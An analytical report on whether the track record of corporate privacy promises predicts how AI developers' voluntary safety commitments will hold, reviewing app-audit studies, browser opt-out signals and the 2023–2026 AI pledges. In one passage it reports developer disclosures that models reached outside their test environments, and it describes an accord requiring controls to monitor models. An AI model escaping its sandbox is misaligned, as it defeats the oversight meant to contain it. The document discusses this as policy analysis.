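# Whether the record of voluntary privacy commitments predicts how AI safety commitments will hold

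## What companies promised on privacy and on AI safety, and what it means for a promise to hold

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct without being required to by law. Companies have made such promises about personal data since the commercial web began in the 1990s, for instance that they would not sell a customer's address. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable AI systems have made similar promises about safety, such as testing before release whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. In both fields, the company usually writes the promise, carries it out and decides when to revise it. Regulators, courts and researchers have compared many of the privacy promises with what the companies did. The AI promises go back little more than three years. Whether the privacy record helps predict how the AI promises will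 hold depends on what the companies promised and what counts as keeping a promise.

### Promises about personal data

The most common form of privacy promise is the privacy policy, in which a company describes what data it collects, how it uses the data and who else receives it. Most companies are now legally required to post one. California has required one since 2004 from commercial websites that collect personal data from its residents, and European law contains a similar duty. A company can still make voluntary commitments in this required document. For example, a company that writes "we never sell your data" goes beyond the notice that the law requires.

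App labels are a shorter version of the same thing. Apple introduced them in its App Store in December 2020, and Google added a similar panel to its Play store in 2022. To list an app, the developer must answer a questionnaire about the data it collects, and the store turns the developer's own answers into a standard summary that users can read before installing.

An industry code is a set of rules that a trade association writes and enforces for its members. US online advertising companies founded one such association, the Network Advertising Initiative, in 2000, and its members promised to let people opt out of targeted advertising. A privacy seal is a badge that a website can display after an outside firm, for a fee, checks the site against the firm's rules. TRUSTe, which began in 1997, ran the best-known seal programme. A seal adds a second promise to the website's own, because the certifier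 is also telling the public that it has checked the site.

### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, polices these promises under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, as summarized in FTC (2016), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. It is material if it is likely to affect what consumers do or decide about the product. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC judges reasonableness from that group's point of view. The FTC also treats injury as likely when a claim is material, because consumers would probably have chosen differently had they known the truth.

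If a weather app's policy says that location data stay on the phone, but the app sends them to an advertiser, the developer has deceived consumers. Although nobody obliged the developer to say anything about location, its false statement counts as deception because a reasonable user would believe it and some users would not have installed the app without it. The FTC does not have to prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone. If the developer had plainly disclosed the sharing, it would not have committed deception, although the FTC might still call the practice unfair. A company can therefore lower its legal risk by keeping its promises, but also by promising less or promising vaguely.

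A first violation of Section 5 usually leads to a consent order rather than a fine. The order is a settlement that binds the company to specified conduct, for 20 years in most privacy cases. Many of these orders also require an assessor, an outside firm usually paid by the company, to report on whether the company is complying. Companies face financial penalties mainly when they violate the order.

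Section 5 is not limited to privacy, and an AI developer's published safety promise is also a statement made in commerce. Materiality is harder to show, because a privacy policy concerns the customer's own data, whereas a promise to test for biological-weapons risk mostly protects people who never bought the product. The FTC presumes that express written claims are material, which would help its case, but a developer could answer that hardly anyone picks a chatbot for its weapons testing. The developer could also argue that a phrase such as "robust internal controls" is too vague to be false.

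### Promises about AI safety

The first large set of AI safety commitments came on 21 July 2023, when the Biden White House announced pledges by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to red-team their models (have people attack them to look for dangerous behaviour), protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, share information about risks, and publish more about what their models can and cannot do. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed to some large gaps. The companies had not said how they would decide whether to let the public download a model's weights, or how a bad red-teaming result would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore run every promised test, find something alarming, release the model anyway and still have kept its word.

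Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has eight points:

1. Red-team models inside and outside the company, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns.
2. Work toward sharing information on risks with other companies and governments.
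3. Invest in security for unreleased model weights, including against insiders.
4. Give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws, for example through bounties.
5. Develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish reports on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of every significant new model release.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
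8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some points are much more specific than others. A missing report under the sixth is easy to notice, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had failed to "prioritise" research under the seventh. Where the September text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the company's own current best, whereas the July text used the industry frontier for comparison. A cheaper or smaller model can therefore fall outside the promise however many people use it.

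The companies meant these commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers some of the same issues. The text of the commitments does not specify whether one state's law is enough to end them.

In the next round, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Others had joined by February 2025. The commitments went further than the White House texts on one point. According to the UK government, companies committed "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. This is the most demanding promise in any of the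 joint texts, though each company decides for itself what "sufficiently" means. The companies also promised accountable governance and public transparency about their approach.

The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks by the AI summit in France in February 2025. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, counts 20 signatories. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic had published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework days before the Seoul summit.

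The frameworks share a basic mechanism. The developer names a capability it considers dangerous, such as giving real help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for that capability and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the developer has committed to add stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the weights or filters that block dangerous requests. It then reports the tests and safeguards in a system card, a document published with the model. Typically, the developer sets the threshold, runs or commissions the test, judges the result and keeps the right to amend the policy.

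### The accord of September 2026

The leading US developers made their most recent joint promise on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a short text at the White House. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Zuckerberg proposed the idea and circulated the draft, according to press accounts collected in Stan's *‘This is a start’* (2026). Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Reporters have called the text both "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

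Its four steps, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, are these:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
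2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and sees that problems are fixed.

In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connects the clause on hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside their test environments.

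The accord contains no penalty, and none of its four steps includes publishing what the auditors find. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism and that Trump left the FTC off the list of agencies he expected to deal with misuse. Days later, Trump named the FTC's chairman as one of the heads of a new White House AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The signatories did write that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

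At first the pledges had no dates either. On 3 December 2026 the task force and the six companies agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, outsiders can now tell if a company misses its deadline to hire an auditor, which was hardly possible under the September text. This may not be a severe test, as NPR observed that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. A company can keep a promise to carry on as usual without showing much about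 whether it would keep one that required a sacrifice.

### Three ways a promise fails

A promise holds when the company does what it said it would, for as long as it said, without weakening the wording. It can fail because the company breaks it, does not carry it out, or weakens it.

A breach is conduct that contradicts a promise still in force. GeoCities, a web-hosting service, told its members it would not share their personal information without permission. In 1998 the FTC charged that it had done so, in the agency's first internet privacy case. An AI example is Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Google had promised in July 2023 to publish a report on every significant new public release, but it published the first safety document on this model about three weeks after people could use it. Google defended the delay by saying the release was experimental. The word "significant"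 is general enough to allow that argument, and breaches of AI promises are often disputable in this way.

Non-performance means the company never carried out a promised action, or there is no public sign that it did. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a US industry group, said its members would honour a browser setting called Do Not Track, but it never put that into effect. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four AI developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Anthropic and OpenAI did give the institute early access to models later that year, so whether a promise without a deadline counts as unperformed can depend on when it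 is checked.

A company weakens a promise when it changes the text to require less. In 2016 Google deleted a promise from its privacy policy that it would keep the browsing records from its advertising business separate from people's names unless they opted in. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Neither company hid the new text, and neither was violating it at the time.

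The law treats breaking a promise differently from weakening one. A breach fits the law of deception best, because the company's conduct contradicts its statement. Weakening a promise is mostly lawful when the change applies only to the future. The FTC has objected when a company applied a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one, as in its 2004 case against the educational publisher Gateway Learning. AI safety promises have no obvious counterpart to data already collected, so the FTC would have much weaker grounds to object if a developer rewrote its safety framework before releasing its next model. Counting only breaches would therefore overstate how well a company kept its promises if it weakened them before acting against them.

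### What it would mean to predict

One way the privacy record could predict how AI safety commitments will hold is by supplying a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new one. A candidate from privacy research is the divergence rate, the share of apps, sites or commitments in a sample where the company's practice differs from its promise. If a third of apps contradict their own privacy labels, one might start by expecting a third of AI safety commitments to fail. But many of those apps come from tiny developers who may have misunderstood a form, while the AI promises come from a handful of very large companies under constant press attention. The estimate would need adjusting for these differences, and it is not obvious whether they should raise or lower it.

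Forecasting for a single company avoids part of the problem, because some companies appear in both records. Google and Meta have each been under an FTC privacy order, and so has Twitter, now X, which xAI bought in 2025. If broken promises reflect a company's habits or management, these histories should help predict how the same companies will treat the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic have much shorter privacy records, which provide little evidence for this kind of forecast.

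The privacy record might instead show which kinds of promise fail, whoever makes them. Promises that outsiders can check may hold better than promises about what happens inside the company, and promises that reduce revenue may fail sooner than promises to publish a document. The detection lag, which is the time between the start of a breach and its becoming publicly known, also matters. If privacy breaches typically stayed hidden for years, three years without a publicly known breach of AI commitments is weak evidence that the commitments are holding. The following sections test all three kinds of prediction, beginning with the base rate, for which researchers have compared the most promises with practice.

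## Software tests that compare apps with their own privacy policies and labels

Researchers can test a phone app's privacy promises without the company's help. The promises are public, in the app's privacy policy and store label, and anyone who controls the phone can record what the app sends over the internet. Most of the checking is automated, so one team can test thousands of apps. Published rates of mismatch between apps' promises and their behavior mostly range from under 10% to about 70%, with a few above 90%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what each team counted as a mismatch, and only a small share of the mismatches are clearly broken promises.

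### How a test works

Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, tested Android apps from the Spanish version of Google's Play store. Their procedure is typical and has four steps:

1. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, read each app's privacy policy and list the types of personal data that the developer said it collected.
2. They ran each app on a phone that they had modified so that they could read its encrypted messages. The app sat idle for two minutes, and then a program tapped and swiped at random for three. The researchers already knew the phone's identifiers, such as its advertising ID (a code that lets advertisers recognise the phone), so they could search the messages for them.
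3. They sorted the claims and the messages into the same categories. A developer may write "information about your device" where the traffic contains a model name, and both belong under "computer information".
4. They counted an app as a mismatch if it sent anything in a category that its policy left out. The mismatch rate is the number of such apps divided by the number of apps with a usable policy.

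An app fails if it sends even one category of data that its policy doesn't list.

This test finds omissions, where the app sends data that the policy does not mention. A contradiction is more serious, because the developer has denied doing what the app does. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each. An emoji keyboard with over 50 million downloads sent users' phone numbers to an advertising company, and its policy did not cover this. A Furby game sent the phone's IMEI, a permanent serial number, to the software company Unity, although the game's developer had written that its apps sent device IDs to no one.

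Some researchers analyse an app's code instead of its traffic. Code analysis can reveal features that a short test never triggers, but an app may contain code that it never runs. In *Analyzing Privacy Implications of Data Collection in Android Automotive OS*, Gözübüyük, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied the software behind car dashboards. One carmaker's policies covered only 13% of the vehicle properties, such as speed or seat position, that they found in its code. They warned that such code may suggest data collection but does not confirm it, so the finding does not show that the cars sent the other 87% anywhere.

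Observed traffic is much better evidence that data left the device, but it misses whatever the app did not send during the test. Moran and colleagues did not log in to accounts or fill in forms, and they call their counts a lower bound. In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) built a device that automatically operates apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset. Exploring an app this way produced about three times as much traffic as leaving it idle.

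### What the 2026 studies found

Of the 2,187 Spanish-store apps with a valid policy, 491 (22.5%) sent a type of data that the policy left out. Among the 1,248 apps that sent any personal data during the test, the rate was 39.3%. When Moran and colleagues compared the traffic with the store labels instead, the rate was far lower, at 188 of 2,441 apps (7.7%).

Most of the gap between the policy test's 22.5% failure rate and the label test's 7.7% comes from a single category of data, so it does not show that developers fill in labels more honestly than they write policies. The category covers the phone's model and the build number of its software, which few users would consider secret. These details made up over 95% of the undeclared items in the policy test. The researchers had a policy category for them but no label category, so no app could fail the label test by sending them. Without that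 policy category, the policy test would have failed at most 9.1% of apps, which is the sum of the rates for the other three categories.

*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) compared the labels and policies of 6,051 Android apps without running them. It checked Google's 14 label categories, once for data that the developer collects and once for data that the developer shares with others. The label and policy disagreed in 33.1% of the comparisons for collection and 31.1% for sharing. For both collection and sharing, over 90% of apps had at least one category that appeared in the policy but not in the label. The percentage of apps is much higher than the percentage of comparisons because each app was checked on 14 categories, and one omission was enough to count it.

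Much of the two-thirds agreement would be expected by chance, because most developers leave most categories blank in both documents. Khatun and Bello corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The scores were 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing.

The score on sharing is low partly because Google doesn't require developers to list data as "shared" if it goes to a service provider, a firm that processes the data only on the developer's behalf. An app can therefore send data to an outside analytics firm and still carry the label "No data shared with third parties". Khatun and Bello give ChatGPT's Android app as an example. Its label listed only device identifiers as shared, while OpenAI's policy described passing several kinds of personal data to hosting, analytics and support companies. They judged that OpenAI was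 within Google's rules, but a user who read only the label would have got the wrong idea of what data OpenAI passed to other companies.

Chen, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Privacy Policies Match with the Logs?*, looked at app logs, the running records of events that help developers find faults. One tester used each of 1,000 Android apps for 15 minutes while a computer saved the phone's log. In 607 cases the log contained personal or device information, and in 603 of those the policy did not mention all of it. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 67.6%, which its results tables do not support.)

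I would put little weight on this 60% as a measure of broken promises.

A log stays on the phone unless the app transmits it, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the apps did. They counted the phone's make and model as sensitive, and these appeared in 551 of the logs. They also counted an app as failing if it had no policy text about logging, which was true of 715 of the 1,000 apps. The command they used saves messages from the whole phone, and some of the email addresses they found did not belong to the test accounts, so the tested app may not have written every entry.

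Xiong and colleagues compared the traffic of 324 Vision Pro apps with each app's privacy policy, its Apple privacy label and a machine-readable declaration that developers submit to Apple. They found at least one violation in 188 apps (58.0%). An app can fail in more ways when it is checked against three documents instead of one, which probably explains part of the difference from the Spanish result.

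### One app under three definitions

The privacy policy of a hypothetical running app lists email addresses, device identifiers and cookies as data the developer collects to provide the service. The app's store label lists only device identifiers. During a test, the app sends the phone's advertising ID and model name to an advertising company. The table shows how the app scores under the three definitions that Moran and colleagues used.

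| What counts as a mismatch | Result for the running app | Share of real apps that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The app sends data missing from its label | Passes, because the label lists identifiers and has no category for the phone's model | 7.7% |
| The app sends data missing from its policy | Fails, because the policy leaves out the phone's model | 22.5% |
| The policy and the label list different data | Fails, because only the policy mentions email addresses | 70.8% |

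The real rates come from overlapping groups of apps in one study, so differences between app stores or years cannot explain the spread. The example app fails the third test even if it never sends an email address, because that test only compares the policy with the label. Some of those failures are probably harmless, since many companies write one policy for their website, accounts and app together, and it covers more than the app's label does. In the Spanish sample, 52.4% of apps had something in the policy that was missing from the label, and 25.4% had something in the label that was missing from the policy.

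### Earlier studies: who receives the data, and why

A test can also take account of who receives the data. Andow and colleagues did this with a tool called PoliCheck, which they ran on 13,796 Android apps. It sorts each transfer of data into one of five groups:

- clear, if the policy names both the type of data and the recipient;
- vague, if the policy covers them only in broad terms, such as "third parties";
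- omitted, if no statement covers the transfer;
- incorrect, if the developer has denied it;
- ambiguous, if the policy contains statements that conflict.

Up to 42.4% of the apps had an omitted or incorrect disclosure. The running app would be among them, because its developer discloses collecting identifiers itself but does not mention giving them to an advertiser. A test that ignored who received the data would have wrongly passed up to 38.4% of apps. All the apps in this sample had sent sensitive data during testing, so the Spanish study's 39.3% is a fairer comparison than its 22.5%.

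Bui, Yao and colleagues (2021) also checked the purpose of each transfer in *Consistency Analysis of Data-Usage Purposes in Mobile Apps*. Their tool, PurPliance, found inconsistencies in 69.66% of about 23,100 Android apps. The running app fails this check too, since its developer mentions providing the service but not advertising. But the researchers had to infer the purpose from the content and context of the traffic, because they could not see what the recipient did with the data.

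Add-ons to ChatGPT had the highest rate of mismatch between privacy policies and data collection. In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) examined 4,592 "Actions", the connections through which customised versions of ChatGPT send data to outside services. In data from May 2024, 5.8% of Actions had a policy consistent with everything they collected. Wu and colleagues read the specifications in which developers describe the data each Action requests, but did not run the Actions.

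Many of these developers seem to have supplied a privacy policy only to meet the requirement. Among the policies that appeared more than once, a third belonged to another service, such as GitHub or Google, and 27% were empty. This is weak evidence of how OpenAI keeps its own promises, although OpenAI required the policies and evidently did not check them well.

Other researchers have focused on app store labels. According to Khatun and Bello's summary, Kollnig and colleagues found that some iPhone apps whose Apple labels declared no data collection still contained and used tracking software. Khandelwal and colleagues found that some developers declared too little on Google's labels and others declared too much. Declaring too much is hard to explain as deception and suggests that many developers did not understand the form.

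Apps also change after the developer writes the policy. *Longitudinal Compliance Analysis of Android Applications with Privacy Policies* (2021), which combines code analysis with observed traffic, reports that newer versions of apps continued to leak more personal data in violation of their policies. Routine updates can make an initially accurate promise false without anyone deciding to break it.

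### How often the software misreads a policy

Precision is the share of a tool's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them on a scale from 0 to 1. Moran and colleagues reported F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.94 on policies that experts had labelled and software had translated into the EU's official languages. Khatun and Bello reported F1 scores of 0.92 for collection and 0.91 for sharing on 100 policies that they labelled by hand. Wu and colleagues reported a recall of 98.8% and a precision of 86.6% for detecting inconsistencies, so about one in seven of the inconsistencies their tool flagged was not real.

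Even small errors of this kind add up when one mismatch is enough to fail an app. Suppose a tool judges each of 14 categories correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it makes at least one error on a policy is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%, so about half of a set of honest apps could fail. The share of individual comparisons that disagree is therefore a safer figure than the share of apps with any disagreement.

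The researchers have to decide how to interpret vague wording. When a developer wrote only "we may share your information", Khatun and Bello assumed that the developer shared every type of data it collected. They made this assumption for 1,315 apps. They estimate that excluding those apps lowers the rate at which labels omit sharing from 26.0% to 20.4%.

The older tools were less accurate. *PoliGraph* (2022) describes a newer policy reader and a recheck of 8,757 apps with policies and traffic from 2019. The recheck showed that PoliCheck had undercounted clear disclosures for every type of data, so some of the problems behind its 42.4% figure may have come from misreading the policies. Bui and colleagues tested how well PolicyLint, the program that PoliCheck uses to read policies, finds contradictory statements within a policy. Its precision was 19% and its recall 10%. PurPliance reached 95%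 precision and 50% recall, so it still missed half of the contradictions.

### What a mismatch says about a broken promise

These tests cannot show whether developers left data out on purpose. Much of the undeclared data comes from software development kits (SDKs), ready-made components that developers add to their apps for tasks such as maps, crash reports or advertising. Many SDKs send device details automatically, and the developer may not know. The Spanish study offers some support for this explanation. Apps from public institutions left data out of their policies much more often than popular commercial apps did (49.5% against 15.1%), and because public institutions have less to gain from advertising, carelessness explains the pattern better than greed does. Khatun and Bello also cite interviews by Li and colleagues with developers filling in Apple's labels, who often misunderstood the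 terms or were unsure what to disclose.

The tests also can't show what a company does with data once it reaches the company's servers. A researcher can see an email address leave the phone, but not whether the company sells it, combines it with other records or deletes it after 30 days as promised. An app can therefore pass every test described here while its developer breaks the promises that users care about most.

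It is also unclear whether an omission breaks a promise. A developer that never mentions the phone's model has not promised not to collect it, but a user may reasonably take a list of collected data to be complete. An omission can be unlawful even if it breaks no promise. European law requires companies to disclose what they collect, and Andow and colleagues note that the FTC has charged app makers over omissions as well as false statements.

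Contradictions are much closer to a breach, and they are far rarer. Andow and colleagues found them in 5.2% of apps, so about 5% is a better starting estimate for the base rate of broken promises than 42% or 70%.

Even so, 5% is probably too low an estimate of how often AI developers will break promises as explicit as theirs. It is a share of all the apps tested, including those whose developers denied nothing. If only a quarter of the policies contained a relevant denial, for example, 5.2% of all apps would mean that about a fifth of the developers who made one had broken it. The headline figures do not include the actual rate among those developers.

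It is also uncertain how far the rates apply to large companies. The rate for popular commercial apps in Spain, 15.1%, is lower than the overall rate, but those apps were compared with apps from public institutions, not small firms. Khatun and Bello found no clear relation between an app's number of downloads and the mismatch between its label and policy. Size alone does not seem to make a company's privacy statements much more consistent.

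## Opt-out signals before and after the law required companies to honour them

Browser signals allow a closer comparison of how well companies keep a privacy promise before and after a law requires it. The app studies could not show this difference, because most of the developers already had a legal duty to describe their data collection. A person turns on a privacy setting once, and the browser sends the same request to every website. Until 2020, companies in the United States could mostly decide whether to respect such requests, and industry groups promised that companies would. California then made one kind of request binding on larger companies. Compliance rose from almost nothing to a little under half of the sites that researchers could test, and it has risen only slightly since late 2023.

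### P3P: promises that browsers could read but not check

The earliest scheme worked in the other direction, with the website sending its promise to the browser. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002 as part of an industry effort at self-regulation. P3P let website owners write their privacy policies as code. A full policy was a long file, while a compact policy was a string of short codes about cookies, the small files that a site or advertiser stores in a browser to recognise it later. For example, the code NOR meant that the site did not keep the data permanently.

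On its default setting, Microsoft's Internet Explorer rejected a cookie from an outside company, such as an advertiser, if the cookie came without a compact policy. It also rejected the cookie if the company declared in the policy that it collected identifying data without giving users a choice. Companies therefore had a strong reason to publish a compact policy but much less reason to make it accurate, because the browser could not check it.

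In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them (33.7%). They checked for nonexistent codes, missing required codes, and codes that contradicted each other. They did not compare the policies with what the sites did, so a policy could pass their checks and still be false. Companies that ran many sites often repeated the same mistake on all of them, and counting each domain once lowers the error rate to 23.7%. Of the 100 most visited websites, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those contained errors.

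Some of the errors were typing mistakes, such as OPT for OTP. Others looked deliberate, because thousands of sites used identical invalid policies that circulated as a way around Internet Explorer's cookie blocking. Leon and colleagues also found that 98% of the invalid policies left the site's cookies unblocked, but this is weaker evidence of intent, since many valid policies would have done the same.

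Although P3P was voluntary, regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a statement consumers could rely on. The FTC could have treated a false policy as deceptive, but by 2010 it had not brought a case over one.

### Opt-out cookies and Do Not Track

Under the advertising industry's own programme, people who did not want targeted advertising could visit a page run by the Network Advertising Initiative, and each member company would store an opt-out cookie in their browser. People who later deleted their cookies, as careful users often do, also deleted their opt-outs. Members that stopped targeting ads at a person could still collect data about them, so the promise was narrower than many users probably assumed. Only 75 advertising firms were taking part in early 2021.

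Do Not Track solved the problem of deleted cookies, because the browser sent the request with every page it loaded. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance promised to honour it, but only for users who had chosen the setting themselves. In May, Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would turn on Do Not Track by default. In October the alliance told its members they could ignore a signal set by a browser maker. The alliance left the World Wide Web Consortium's working group on the standard in September 2013, after two years of argument over what counted as tracking. The consortium closed the group in January 2019, and Apple and later Mozilla removed the setting from their browsers.

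Microsoft's decision gave the industry a reason to back out, but it does not explain why members also ignored people who had chosen the setting themselves. Honouring the signal would have cost members advertising revenue, and they faced no consequences for ignoring it.

California passed a law on Do Not Track, but it only required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal. Many companies complied by writing that they ignored it. In *PrivAudit*, Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026) used a language model to read the policies of websites covered by California's later privacy law. In 33.5% of the 567 policies, the company said it did not honour Do Not Track, in 2.1% it said it did, and in the rest it did not say.

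### What California's law requires

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), passed in 2018, gives Californians the right to stop a business from selling their personal data or sharing it for advertising based on their activity across sites. It covers for-profit companies that have yearly revenue of about $25 million or more, handle the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

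Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser signal that makes this request automatically. The browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to every message it sends to a website. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo have GPC built in, while Google Chrome users have needed an add-on. Businesses covered by the law must treat the signal as a valid opt-out, whether or not they have promised to.

A company that must honour the signal can still use the data itself and pass it to a service provider whose contract forbids the provider from using it for its own purposes. Only the state can penalise a company for ignoring the signal, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 in some cases. By July 2026 at least fifteen states had laws that let people opt out by browser signal, according to a Congressional Research Service memo published with a letter by Senator Ron Wyden (2026).

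### How a crawler tests GPC

A crawler is a program that visits websites automatically. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, sent one to 11,708 sites in December 2023, February 2024 and April 2024, using an internet address in Los Angeles. At each site it did the following:

1. It checked whether the page loaded code from companies that typically buy or collect personal data.
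2. It read the site's opt-out strings, the short records that tell advertisers what the visitor has chosen.
3. It switched on GPC and reloaded the page.
4. It read the strings again to see whether they now recorded an opt-out.

The simplest of these records, the US Privacy String, has four characters. Suppose a shoe shop's string reads 1YNN on the first visit. The 1 is the version number, the Y means the shop has told visitors about their right to opt out, the first N means this visitor has not opted out, and the last N concerns an industry contract. After the crawler turns on GPC, the string should read 1YYN. If it still reads 1YNN, the shop is telling its advertisers that they may keep using the visitor's data.

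The researchers also checked a newer string that covers several states' laws, a cookie set by the consent software company OneTrust, and a public file where a site can declare that it supports GPC. To pass, a site had to show an opt-out in whichever of the four it used.

In December 2023, 44% of the sites passed (1,411 of 3,226), compared with 43% in February and 45% in April. Sites that did not opt the visitor out in any of their records made up 46%, 45% and 45% in those months. The remaining tenth or so gave advertisers contradictory information. These percentages exclude about two-thirds of the sites that appeared to sell or share data, because those sites used none of the four records the crawler could read. Some of them may honour GPC in another way.

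In April 2024, 68% of the OneTrust cookies registered the opt-out, against 44% of the US Privacy Strings and 15% of the newer strings. Part of the gap came from a bug at Raptive, a company that handles advertising for many websites. Raptive had put its GPC check in the wrong file, so the check ran too late on a new visitor's first page. It fixed the bug after Hausladen and colleagues reported it. Counting Raptive's 192 sites as compliant would raise the 15% to 36%, which would close about 40% of the gap between the newer strings and the OneTrust cookies.

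The increase is large over a longer period. In February 2021, fewer than ten websites had adopted GPC. Hausladen and colleagues cite a compliance rate of 12% for August 2022 from *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* (Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues, 2023). By December 2023, the rate had more than tripled. Between those dates, California announced its first penalty for ignoring GPC and a stricter version of the law took effect, so the timing is consistent with companies responding to enforcement.

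The trend is less certain than these figures suggest, because each team chose its sites differently. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) cites earlier studies of the US Privacy String alone that found compliance rates of 12.5%, 38% and 50%. In Aziz and Wilson's August 2025 crawl, 46.6% of the sites with that string set it correctly, and 47.2% of the sites with the newer string set that one correctly. The newer string's rise from 15% is partly due to their test being more lenient than the one Hausladen and colleagues used.

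### Whether the tracking stops

A correct string is only a message to advertisers, and Aziz and Wilson found that 82.7% of the advertisers in their data were never sent either string. They also counted tracking pixels, invisible images that notify an outside company of a visit. After the visitor opted out, between 5% and 7% of sites stopped loading these pixels, while 29% to 38% loaded at least as many as before.

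Dawoud and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison of a signal that companies could choose to honour with one that the law required them to honour. In mid-2025 they visited the same websites from California with no signal, with Do Not Track and with GPC. The law covers 552 of the 915 sites that set cookies. The other 363 include charities and public bodies. The table shows how much each signal reduced targeting cookies, which are used for advertising. Third-party cookies here are those created by an outside company's code.

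| Cookies and sites | Reduction with Do Not Track | Reduction with GPC |
|---|---|---|
| All targeting cookies, covered sites | 34% | 55% |
| All targeting cookies, other sites | 44% | 56% |
| Third-party targeting cookies, covered sites | 8% | 41% |
| Third-party targeting cookies, other sites | 23% | 34% |

Third-party targeting cookies are the more relevant measure of the law's effect, because the law is about passing data to other companies. On covered sites, GPC reduced these cookies by 33 percentage points more than Do Not Track did, compared with 11 points more on other sites. GPC reduced targeting cookies as a whole by about the same share on both kinds of site, so by that measure the law seems to have made no difference. A legal duty would produce the third-party pattern, but the pattern is thin evidence. Cookies vary from one visit to the next, and the figures come from a single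 crawl, so some of the apparent response to Do Not Track may be chance. Many sites also use the same advertising software, which may react to GPC in the same way whether or not the law covers the site, and this would hide some of the law's effect.

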